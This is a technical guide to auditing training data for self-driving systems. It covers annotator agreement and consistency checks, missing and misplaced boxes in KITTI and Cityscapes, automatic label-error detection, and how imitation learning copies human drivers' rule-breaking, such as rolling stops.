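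Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators whether a model's planned path added any threat compared with an expert driver's path. Three members of the research team reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 on 151 scenes, while two people from outside the team were less consistent. At first only one of the three researchers, who knew the full list of threats, labelled as intended. The other two did so after the team added more worked examples to the guide. This is good evidence that people can learn a standard from examples, though not that the standard is right.

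The team had also removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future and excluded "not sure" answers from the comparison. Such filtering can make a task look easier than it is. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) criticises earlier text studies for discarding items without a majority answer before computing kappa, and computes its own kappa on all items. A developer who filters should report agreement both before and after filtering.

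### Does an annotator agree with themselves?

Two annotators may disagree because one was careless or because they hold different but stable views. Hidden repeats help distinguish these cases. The developer shows an annotator an earlier clip again, after a delay and without warning, and compares the two answers.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for annotators who rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. The annotators rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have had fairly steady but different ideas of what "similar" meant. A clearer definition might have improved agreement, while more careful rating probably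 would not have helped much.

Clips that are shown twice to test an annotator's consistency need to be chosen with care. An annotator will remember a spectacular crash and repeat the old answer, and easy clips, such as an empty motorway, will make anyone look consistent. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) is a study of medieval Latin in which one person labelled recurring phrases weeks or months apart. It reports agreement of more than 99% on parts of speech, but treats this as an upper bound because it is easiest to be consistent where the material repeats. It adds that a second annotator might have labelled the phrases differently.

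An annotator may also time events more consistently than they name them. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the text in much the same places each time but gave the parts different names. An annotator of driving could likewise be consistent about when a car began to swerve but not about whether the swerve was "evasive" or "careless", so timing and naming are worth scoring separately.

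**Swapped order.** Annotators who choose the better of two videos may favour the one on the left, or the one they saw first. To test for this, the developer shows each pair again with the positions swapped. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs twice and picks a different video the second time for 20 of them. If these changes were random, about ten would come from choosing the left side twice and ten from choosing the right side twice. If 17 come from choosing the left side twice, the annotator almost certainly favours that side, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. Showing each pair in a random order stops this preference from favouring one model, but the preference still adds noise.

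Mirrored scenes can show whether an annotator is consistent. If an obstacle moves from the left of the lane to the right, an annotator who said "pass on the right" should now say "pass on the left". Tang and colleagues placed the same dog on the left, in the centre and on the right of a lane, and the acceptable manoeuvres changed accordingly. Flipping a video is risky because it makes signs unreadable and moves traffic to the other side of the road, where different turning rules apply. Moving only the obstacle also changes the problem on a two-way road, because passing on one side brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Simulated one-way streets are therefore the safest scenes to use.

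**Cycles.** An annotator who prefers drive A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If they choose C over A, their answers form a cycle. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so someone choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average. This check doesn't require showing any pair twice. Comparing every pair among five drives takes ten comparisons and gives ten triples to check.

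A careful annotator who follows one rule throughout can still produce a cycle. Suppose three cars follow the vehicle ahead at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 seconds, and the closer followers make better progress. An annotator prefers the car with the longer gap, unless the gaps differ by less than 0.3 seconds, in which case they prefer the car that makes better progress. They will choose the 1.8-second car over the 2.0-second one and the 1.6-second car over the 1.8-second one, but the 2.0-second car over the 1.6-second one, which completes the cycle. The absence of cycles does not show good judgement either, because an annotator who always prefers the car that makes the most progress, however dangerous, will never produce one.

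Annotators' standards can drift during a shift as they tire, or during a project as they gain experience. The developer can detect this by putting the same small set of clips into the queue at the beginning, middle and end. The order of the other clips should be random, because a night shift that receives all the night scenes will appear to drift. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes people labelling the same texts before and after a project to measure how their competence developed. A change may therefore be an improvement, in which case the early labels need to be checked again. If all the annotators drift together, agreement between them will stay high, and only the repeated clips will show the change.

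### How many repeats are enough

If an annotator really gives the same answer 90% of the time, the estimate from a limited number of repeats will have roughly these margins:

| Repeats per annotator | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 percentage points |
| 50 | ±8 |
| 100 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±3 |

About a hundred repeats per annotator is enough to tell a consistent person from an erratic one, but not to detect a small drift. If the developer compares two separate sets of a hundred, the margin on the difference is about ±8 points. Using the same clips both times narrows the margin, as does pooling annotators who work under the same conditions. A perfect score on a few repeats means little, because a person who changes their answer 10% of the time could still complete 30 repeats without a change.

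Randomly chosen repeats also include few rare hazards. In the kappa example, a hundred random clips would include about four that a given annotator had called unsafe. It is better to take about half the repeats from clips that any annotator flagged and half from the rest, and to report the two rates separately. An overall rate for the dataset then requires weighting each rate by its group's share of the dataset.

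Repeating clips costs money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* warns that longer annotation work can increase carelessness and fatigue. Repeated clips should therefore replace some of the day's normal clips instead of adding to them.

### Telling shared bias from real ambiguity

High agreement may come from a shared mistake. Betschinske and Peters told their three annotators to report any recording in which the boxes around two vehicles overlapped, which suggested a fault in the data. Software found 38 such events from the coordinates, including one that all three annotators had missed. A guideline can also bias all annotators in the same direction. The guideline for *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark of safety warnings, tells annotators to mark the start of a risk late when the start is unclear. This avoids penalising reasonable warnings, but a model that learned from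 such labels might react late.

Low agreement may come from an ambiguous scene. In *CoLT-Drive*, reviewers gave different lists for 35.6% of images with road hazards such as potholes and oil spills, compared with 21.5% overall. Tang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about whether to stay in lane, steer round the hazard or stop. Sun and colleagues found a mixture of causes. Some annotators thought a road was one-way, so they saw no danger in drifting left. Others didn't notice that a path crossed a double yellow line because they hadn't used the magnifier. A closer look would have corrected that mistake, but the annotators who misread the road may have needed to see more of the scene.

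Comparing how often each person flags a hazard is a useful first step. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement fell when a new annotator joined who flagged 66.7% of items, while the other two flagged 30.0% and 24.7%. The comparison shows which annotator differs from the others, but that annotator may be the only one who is right.

Nassar and colleagues give a reason to be careful about removing such annotators. They left out each of four annotators in turn and found that one lowered agreement on a set of drone images. A detector trained without that person's labels did best when the test labels came from the other three and each detector drew a similar number of boxes. When the number of boxes was not kept similar and the test used the labels originally released with the images, the same detector did worst, scoring 0.42, compared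 with 0.46 to 0.50 for the others. The original labels followed different conventions, such as leaving out parked bicycles, so this result does not show who was right. But a test that uses the majority's labels will favour a model trained on the majority's labels.

To find the cause, the developer needs the hidden repeats and specialists who have not read the guideline, as in its pilot. The specialists should work alone and without seeing the labels.

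| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators disagree, and change their own answers on repeats | Carelessness, or too little information | Allow more time; show longer footage and other camera views |
| Annotators disagree but are individually stable, and specialists agree | Personal habits, or an unclear guideline | Ask which rule each annotator applied, then rewrite it |
| Annotators disagree but are individually stable, and specialists also split | More than one defensible answer | Keep the share of annotators who gave each answer |
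| Annotators agree, and specialists agree on a different answer | Shared bias | Look for the instruction, tool or background they have in common |

Specialists sometimes disagree because a term has not been defined. While preparing *RiskCueBench* (2026), annotators watched a car drift slowly towards another lane before a crash. They disagreed about whether the risk began with the first small deviation or only when the car came near the neighbouring vehicle. A guideline can resolve this by specifying which moment counts, but it cannot determine what an undecided pedestrian will do. Requiring everyone to answer "crossing" would raise kappa without improving anyone's knowledge of what the pedestrian will do.

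The specialists could share the annotators' bias, so a measurement, where one exists, is better evidence than another opinion. The developer can check a judgment about following distance against the recorded gap, and a judgment about speeding against the road's speed limit. The sample must include clips on which all the annotators agreed, because most review procedures send only disputed clips to an expert and therefore miss errors that every annotator made.

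## Checking labels on objects in the road scene

Object labels are easier to check than judgments about driving because they usually concern matters of fact, such as whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Someone can look at the image again, more slowly, and find errors that every annotator made the first time. Researchers who rechecked two widely used driving datasets in this way found many errors, although the count depends heavily on which objects one thinks the annotators should have labelled.

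### How labelling errors become habits

A detector is the part of perception that draws boxes round objects and names them. During training, a program compares many regions of each image with the annotators' boxes. Regions that match a box become examples of the box's class, and the rest become examples of background. As *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection from Sparsely Annotated Objects* (2018) explains, this standard procedure assumes that the annotators labelled everything. If they missed a pedestrian, training penalises the detector for finding that person. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in current detectors.

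A simplified calculation shows when this matters. Suppose annotators miss a share m of the pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars, and nothing in the images distinguishes the people they missed from the people they labelled. If the detector gives each of them a probability p of being a pedestrian, the average loss under the usual logarithmic penalty is

−(1 − m) log p − m log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 1 − m. If annotators miss 10% of these pedestrians, the detector's confidence tends towards 90%, and the omissions do little harm. If they miss 60%, it tends towards 40%. A car whose software discards detections below 50% confidence would ignore nearly all half-hidden pedestrians, even though the annotators labelled 40% of them.

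Detectors also learn where annotators put the edges of a box. If annotators consistently draw boxes too narrow around parked cars, the planner will leave too little room when passing them. Wrong class labels affect predictions of how an object will move. If annotators often label cyclists as pedestrians, a cyclist may reach a junction much sooner than the car predicts.

*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes misdrawn boxes to tired annotators, and suggests that such errors depend on the annotator rather than the image. This is probably less true of missing boxes, since the objects missed are mostly small.

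### What a second look at KITTI and Cityscapes found

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. They split the job into small tasks and paid a crowdsourcing provider for 5,000 hours of work.

First, three annotators in turn put a point on every object of a given class, including doubtful ones. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. One annotator then drew a box round each marked object, and a second checked it. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve", and the team stored their answers as a soft label. Ambiguous objects received further rounds of answers, up to 44 in total. Experts looked for missing objects and removed duplicate boxes.

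To estimate how many objects each set of labels missed, experts searched 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for every visible object.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the original labels | 39,597 | 62,649 |
| Boxes in the new labels | 63,348 | 65,856 |
| Increase | 60.0% | 5.1% |
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects missing from the new labels | 11.6% | 3.8% |

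The number of labelled pedestrians in KITTI rose from 4,487 to 7,381, and the number of seated people from 222 to 1,030.

KITTI's annotators left most of the 60% unlabelled on purpose. The dataset's creators marked some areas of each image, often with distant or crowded objects, as "don't care" regions, and annotators did not label individual objects there. The new annotators labelled everything. Penquitt and colleagues also count the missing boxes under narrower definitions, shown below as percentages of the number of original labels.

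| Objects counted | Missing from the whole image | Missing outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any size; at least 50% of answers name the class | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall; at least 80% of answers name the class | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

KITTI's original annotators therefore missed few large, obvious objects. But missing an object that looks small in the image can still be dangerous. With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 m (720 × 1.7/40). The stricter count leaves out people of that height who are farther away, and a car at 45 mph covers 31 m in about a second and a half.

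The paper concludes that missing boxes are the main source of label errors in all four datasets. Under the stricter definition, this holds only for Cityscapes. KITTI has 2,174 misplaced boxes by that definition, more than twice the number of missing ones, and 479 boxes with the wrong class. A box counts as misplaced if its IoU with an original box is between 0.1 and 0.5, so some boxes counted as misplaced are actually missing boxes that overlap a neighbouring object's box.

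The new labels also miss some objects. The team found 849 boxes in KITTI's original labels that had no counterpart in the new ones, and accepted 594 of them as valid after review. A developer who replaces old labels without comparing them to the new ones will lose some correct boxes.

### Detectors learn the labelling convention

Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the labelled objects, places its boxes accurately and gives its correct boxes more confidence than its false ones. The KITTI scores are below. The new labels here include only objects for which at least 80% of answers gave the class.

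| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The last three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for any class a user names in words. Grounding DINO's boxes were the same in both tests. Every distant car it found in an unlabelled area counted as a false alarm against the original labels, but many of these counted as correct detections against the new ones. RT-DETR-L had learned from KITTI both what objects look like and which ones KITTI's annotators box. Learning the annotators' choices raised its score on labels that followed the same convention and lowered it on labels that did not.

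The paper describes the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. A developer using the original labels to choose a detector would have picked the one that had best learned how KITTI's annotators labeled objects.

RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4, so missing distant objects cannot be the whole explanation. The two sets of labels may also differ in how they define classes or draw boxes around partly hidden objects. The experiment does not separate these causes.

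Retraining confirmed the effect of the convention. RT-DETR-L scored 34.1 points higher on the new labels and 44.0 points lower on the old ones when the team trained it on the new labels instead of the old. Each set of labels favours the detector trained on it, so these scores don't show which version detects objects better. The authors note that testing this would take a third set of labels or a different task.

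"Don't care" regions are a reasonable way to save money, provided the training program ignores them too. If it treats them as background, the detector learns to classify distant cars as background.

### Does suggesting a class sway the annotators?

When the 11 annotators in the re-annotation study chose a class, they were already shown a suggestion, which was the class the first annotator had been looking for. Suggestions make the work faster, but people tend to accept plausible ones. This proposal bias would make the soft labels look more certain than they should.

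To measure it, Penquitt and colleagues took 1,000 random objects from each dataset and from each of COCO's broad categories. They had 11 annotators classify the objects with no suggestion and with the classes in mixed order, then compared the average share of answers that went to the suggested class.

| Objects | Without a suggestion | With a suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
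| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |
| COCO kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |

The suggestion had a large effect on labels for kitchen items, where a bowl seen from above can look like a cup. It had a moderate effect on Cityscapes and produced no sign of bias on KITTI. The size of the bias evidently depends on how easy the classes are to confuse, so developers cannot assume that a figure from another dataset applies to their own. Labelling without a suggestion took about twice as long, which is practical for a test sample but perhaps not for a whole dataset.

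The team also tried to remove the bias by calculation. For kitchen items, they multiplied the suggested class's share of answers by 0.3, then rescaled all the shares to add up to one. If "cup" was the suggestion and got 10 of 11 answers, its share would fall from 91% to 75%, but a unanimous "cup" would stay at 100%. This correction cut the excess from 16.8 points to 7.2. On Cityscapes, the best correction they found only reduced it from 6.1 points to 5.5.

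The same test would suit any project in which software fills in a label and a person confirms it. Answers given without a suggestion may still be wrong, but a suggestion did not cause the mistake.

### Finding errors automatically

Re-annotating everything is expensive, so developers use software to select which labels people should check. Most methods run a detector over the labelled images and list the places where its output differs from the annotations. The list is far too long to review in full. With Grounding DINO on KITTI, it contained nearly all the label errors, but fewer than 2% of its entries were errors. The methods differ in how they rank the entries.

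Earlier tests mostly used errors that researchers had inserted into clean data. Penquitt and colleagues used the real errors from their re-annotation to compare four ways of ranking possible errors. The simplest puts the detector's most confident disagreements with the labels first. ObjectLab also weighs how good the labels on the whole image seem to be, and MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether each detection is correct. Loss inspection looks for labels that give the detector an unusually high training loss. In the KITTI results below, precision is the share of flagged items that were real errors, recall is the share of real errors that the method flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

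| Ranking | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 36.9% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 22.9% |

Confidence ranking also did best on the other three datasets, with an F1 of 34.2% on Cityscapes. These figures are somewhat inflated for every method, because the team chose each cut-off after seeing which one gave the best F1, while a developer would have to guess it. When the team counted only large, clear errors, MetaDetect did best on KITTI, with 40.7% against 28.8% for confidence ranking.

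The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the ranking. Loss inspection works only with certain detectors, so its figures come from Cascade R-CNN, which the team had trained on each dataset's original labels. Ranking Cascade R-CNN's disagreements by confidence gave an F1 of only 29.3% on KITTI, and its full, unranked list contained only 62% of the errors. Grounding DINO's list was much longer, which partly explains the gap between the two detectors. But a detector that has learned from the original labels to ignore distant cars will also fail to flag their missing boxes.

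An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the same weakness. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They report that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, based on 97 missing and 109 misplaced boxes. This counts only pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, and identified by annotators with at least 80% probability. When pedestrians of every size, all regions and less certain cases were included, the share was 49%. "At least" is a little strong, since raising the minimum height to 40 pixels lowers the share to about 13%.

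Automatic methods missed many of these errors. Of 330 that met the height and certainty limits, including some in "don't care" regions, one detector's predictions covered at most 186 and another's at most 260. Up to 44% went undetected, and up to 66% when the team also counted smaller and less certain pedestrians. The detectors rarely proposed small pedestrians, which the team attributes to the small number of them in the training data.

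The 2025 study also tested how carefully people need to check the proposals. The method that took the least work, about 38 seconds per box, asked 11 annotators only whether the object was a pedestrian. It introduced several hundred new errors, and the study concludes that low-quality correction adds more errors than it removes. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, with extra answers for disputed boxes, gave better results but took about 78 seconds per box.

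Chance explains part of the difference. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call an object a pedestrian, and the developer requires 80% agreement. The object will reach that threshold by chance about 31% of the time with 11 answers, but only about 6% of the time with 44.

**Vision-language models** can do some of the checking because they answer questions about an image in words. In *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), from Mercedes-Benz, a detector first lists where its output differs from the labels. A vision-language model then receives a crop of the image with the box drawn on it and checks whether the box contains the named object and fits it well.

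The team inserted errors into about 30% of a set of KITTI labels and measured how many of the inserted errors on the detector's list each model caught.

| Model | Misplaced box | Wrong class | Missing box | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, as released | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned with written reasoning | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

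Without fine-tuning, the models were weakest at judging whether a box was in the right place, though newer models may well be better at it. The fine-tuned model was trained on errors that the team created in the same artificial way as the test errors, so real errors are a harder test. On unaltered KITTI labels, it flagged 71 as wrong, and the team confirmed 39 of them. Many of these were boxes on objects completely hidden from the camera.

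In the test with inserted errors, fully automatic cleaning with the fine-tuned model removed 696 of 758 bad labels but also 46 good ones. Vasa and colleagues say that the good labels it removed were often unusual or ambiguous cases, which are the examples a detector most needs. Sending flagged labels to a person is safer than deleting them. Vasa and colleagues also acknowledge that if annotators make the same error consistently, the detector may learn it and never flag it.

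Some checks depend less on what the detector learned from the labels. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that real objects persist. If a detector finds a truck in frame after frame, with a plausible size and speed, and no annotator has boxed it, the label is probably missing. The paper shows an unlabelled truck within 25 m of the car in data that a commercial vendor labelled for Lyft.

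The manufacturer's specifications are an independent reference for the size of a vehicle's box. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) had vision-language models identify a vehicle's make, model and generation from photographs and supply its factory dimensions. The best model identified 98.1% of vehicles correctly. Its widths differed from the human labels by about 8 cm on average, and its lengths by about 26 cm. The researchers found that its dimensions could be more accurate than the initial human labels when another object hid much of the vehicle. The labeling guideline still has to define the edges of the box. Aurora, where the researchers work, leaves out small side mirrors, but another company might include them.

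### A procedure for reviewing object labels

The developer should begin with a random sample of images, because a sample of images the software flagged cannot show how many errors it missed. Rare and dangerous scenes need a separate sample with its own error rate. If the true miss rate is 10%, a sample of 1,000 objects gives a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. The real margin will be wider because missed objects cluster in crowded scenes.

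The developer should set the minimum object size, the overlap that counts as a match and the treatment of ignored regions before anyone looks at the results. Depending on these choices, KITTI's missing boxes amount to between 1% and 57% of its labels, so a developer who chose afterwards could easily pick a flattering definition. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, followed this rule when checking automatically generated vehicle labels against the simulator's record of each pixel. It also split the result by distance, which showed a gap that the 87.8% average hid. The labels covered 99.9% of vehicles closer than about 20 m but only 72.0% at about 70 to 100 m.

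New annotators then label the sample without seeing the original boxes, a detector's predictions or a suggested class. They need a rule for whether a box should include the hidden parts of an object. In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues found that some annotators boxed a person's whole estimated body and others only the visible part. Where the old and new labels differ, an expert should decide between them without knowing which is which.

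Two independent sets of labels also give a rough estimate of how many objects both missed. If the original annotators found 900 real objects, the new annotators found 950, and 830 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 900 × 950/830, or about 1,030. The two groups together found 1,020, so roughly ten are still missing. The estimate is probably too low, because objects that are hard for one group to see are also hard for the other.

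The expert classifies each confirmed error as a missing, extra, misplaced or misnamed box, and records the annotator, the guideline version, the object's distance and how much of it was visible. Errors that cluster in one annotator's late shifts suggest fatigue. If they cluster on one kind of object across all annotators, the guideline or the labelling tool is a more likely cause.

The order of repair should depend on what the error could make the car do.

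| Error | Possible effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators often miss pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars | The car does not brake | Correct first, and search the whole dataset for more |
| Annotators often label cyclists as pedestrians | The car turns across a cyclist it expects to move at walking pace | High |
| Boxes end short of the rear of the vehicle ahead | The car follows too closely | High |
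| One parked car has no box, 80 m away on a side street | Probably none | Correct with the next routine batch |

Repeated errors take priority over isolated ones of similar severity because a detector is more likely to learn them. To find more examples of a repeated error, the developer can run a detector that was not trained on these labels and rank its disagreements with them by confidence. People should confirm each correction with the care that the 2025 study found necessary. The developer should then use a fresh blind sample to check whether the repair removed more errors than it added. Keeping that sample out of training allows the developer to use it to audit the detector as well.

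## Learning from recorded human driving

An expert can check a box drawn around a pedestrian by looking at the image again, but a driving demonstration has no comparable check because its label is whatever the recorded driver did next. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a model will learn to do the same even from accurate recordings.

### One stop line, two habits

Suppose 90% of drivers cross a stop line at 2 m/s (about 4.5 mph) and 10% stop completely, and nothing in the sensor readings shows which kind of driver is at the wheel. A behaviour-cloning model that predicts a single speed v at the line and minimises squared error has an average loss of

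0.9(v − 2)² + 0.1(v − 0)²

The mean squared error is smallest at v = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 m/s, a speed that nobody drove. Minimising the absolute error instead gives the median, 2 m/s, and the drivers who stopped have no effect on it.

A model can also learn a probability for each action. If it samples from those probabilities, it rolls through 90% of stop signs and stops at three in a row only once in a thousand tries. If it always takes the most probable action, it rolls through every sign, so every car has a habit that only most of the drivers had. None of these models stops reliably, and more recordings of the same drivers would not change that.

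Drivers probably stop more often when another car is coming, and a model can learn this because the sensors record the other car. It will then stop for traffic and roll through empty junctions, which matches the human habit more closely but still breaks the law.

Some planners avoid the averaging by proposing several paths and training only the one closest to what the demonstrator did. One proposal can then learn to roll through a junction and another to stop. *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, does this and uses a second component to choose among the proposals, scoring them on collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision, comfort and direction of travel. None of these criteria rewards a full stop at an empty junction, and stopping lowers the progress score.

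### How Tesla taught a learned system to stop

The best-known public case is version 12 of Tesla's FSD, which replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a network trained on video of people driving. Musk livestreamed a drive with it in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk saying that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed for the stop sign but did not stop, and drove over the painted stop marker. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed.

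Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first put the figure at 5% and his colleague corrected him. In that account, the 0.5% is the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at all stop signs. A driver who halts at nine signs out of ten would not count, so the share of stop-sign approaches that end in a full stop could be much higher.

According to Musk, Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Neither article explains how, but one plausible method is to give full stops extra weight in training. If full stops made up 0.5% of approaches, each would have to count 199 times as much as a rolling stop to supply half of the total weight. Whatever Tesla had done by then, the car still rolled through that junction.

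The 2022 recall concerned a function that engineers had programmed into earlier software, so it is not evidence about imitation. Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign*, notes that the problem seemed to coincide with the introduction of selectable driving modes called Chill, Average and Assertive.

### Other sources of skew

Hiring professional drivers does not remove common rule-breaking from recorded driving. *TreeIRL* (2025) reports that the Las Vegas recordings in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, come from expert drivers. Yet *Plan-R1* (2025) shows that two planners trained only on expert demonstrations copied the experts' speeding.

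Skill varies within a dataset too. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the recorded driver hesitates or stays put although the road ahead looks clear. Its developers picked these scenes to show their own system driving on, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is. Some drivers may also have noticed something the cameras missed.

Such hidden causes can lead the model to learn the wrong cue. Suppose drivers pull over when they hear a siren, but the car has no microphone. The cars ahead usually brake at the same moment, so the model may learn to pull over when it sees brake lights. It will then pull over in ordinary queues and fail to pull over for an ambulance on an empty road. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) warns that imitation can pick up cues like this, which accompany good driving without causing it.

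Where driving is recorded and which drivers are sampled can also bias a model. A model trained only on the Las Vegas recordings would learn that area's following distances and merging habits as if they applied everywhere. Over-representing some drivers, such as the VIPs described by Tesla's annotators, has the same effect on a smaller scale.

### Do passengers want a copy of their own driving?

One defence of imitation is that people will be most comfortable in a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 9.6-mile course in the first session, then rode as passengers through parts of it in the second. They experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the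 recorded paths so that the students would not recognise their own driving by its quirks.

The students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. On each task, 80–93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46–67% had misidentified it. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (0.86), but the style they believed was theirs correlated less with their real one (0.40).

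The study is small, and its evidence is weaker than the overall result suggests. The main test counts each student's choice on each task as a separate observation, although choices by the same person are related. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when analyzed individually. On another task, several students drove more defensively than the "defensive" car.

Later studies found more variation between people. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that imitates a person's highway driving and can make the imitation more aggressive or cautious. Of 24 people who tried it in a moving simulator, more than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the imitation of themselves, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version higher. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive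 version as more competent and trustworthy, which does not fit a general preference for caution. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) looked only at steering, on a simulated rural road in Germany. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The 32 who finished rated a passive style, which cut corners less and moved away from oncoming trucks, at an average of 8.4 out of 10 for comfort, compared with 7.1 for a replay of their own steering. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own. Most participants preferred the passive style, but some preferred their own.

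The studies suggest that a demonstration is weak evidence of how the driver would like to be driven. To learn that, a developer has to ask people after they have ridden in the car. Their answers concern comfort and trust, though, and passengers may like a driving style that is unlawful.

### Checking the recordings

Developers can audit demonstrations before training, since each recording contains the car's speed and position. The definitions of driving violations that *TreeIRL* uses to score planners work equally well for human drivers. *TreeIRL* counts a traffic-light violation when the car crosses a stop line during a red light, and a drivable-area violation when the car is more than 0.3 m outside the mapped road.

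| Check | What to compute | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Recorded speed minus the limit at that point | The map has an old limit |
| Stop signs | Lowest speed before the line, and where the car reached it | The map marks a yield line as a stop line |
| Red lights | Whether the car crossed the line on red | The car was already over the line when the light changed |
| Near-misses | Time to collision, or very hard braking | The driver skilfully avoided someone else's mistake |

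Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 15 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, ran into two of these false alarms while training driving models for Tartu, Estonia. Their map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, so a check based on it would flag drivers who lawfully kept moving at a yield sign. They also reviewed 110 red-light violations by one model in the CARLA simulator. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which their training rules allowed but CARLA's did not.

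The next step is to split the results by driver and by place. If full stops make up 10% of approaches, two drivers out of twenty might make all of them, which points to personal habits. Or everyone might stop at one junction and nowhere else, which points to something about the junction, such as a hedge that forces people to halt. Small counts leave these rates uncertain, since a driver who stopped at none of 20 signs might still stop about 14% of the time.

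A person should review near-misses, because the measurements look similar whether the driver was careless or avoided a crash that another driver nearly caused.

### Filtering and weighting

Filtering removes demonstrations that fail a check. If it removes every rolling stop, the stop-line model learns only from full stops and predicts a speed of 0 m/s.

Filtering may leave an unrepresentative sample, however. Suppose a dataset records 1,000 approaches to junctions. Drivers stopped in 90 of the 300 approaches with cross traffic and in ten of the 700 at empty junctions. Keeping only the approaches where drivers stopped leaves 100 examples, 90 of which have another car in view. The model may learn that the other car is the reason to stop, because it has only ten examples of stopping at an empty junction, where it most needs them. A filter on hard braking has a worse side effect, because along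 with careless stops it removes emergency stops, which are rare, skilled manoeuvres that the model can hardly learn from ordinary driving.

Tesla used human judgment to filter its driving data. Greenspun (2023) quotes a biography of Musk in which Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Annotators, many of them in Buffalo, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". But a passenger might well give five stars to a driver who rolls smoothly through an empty junction. The filter was apparently in use by early 2023, but the car on the livestream that August still rolled over the marker. Such a filter replaces the drivers' habits with the graders' idea of good driving, so graders need a guideline as much as other annotators do.

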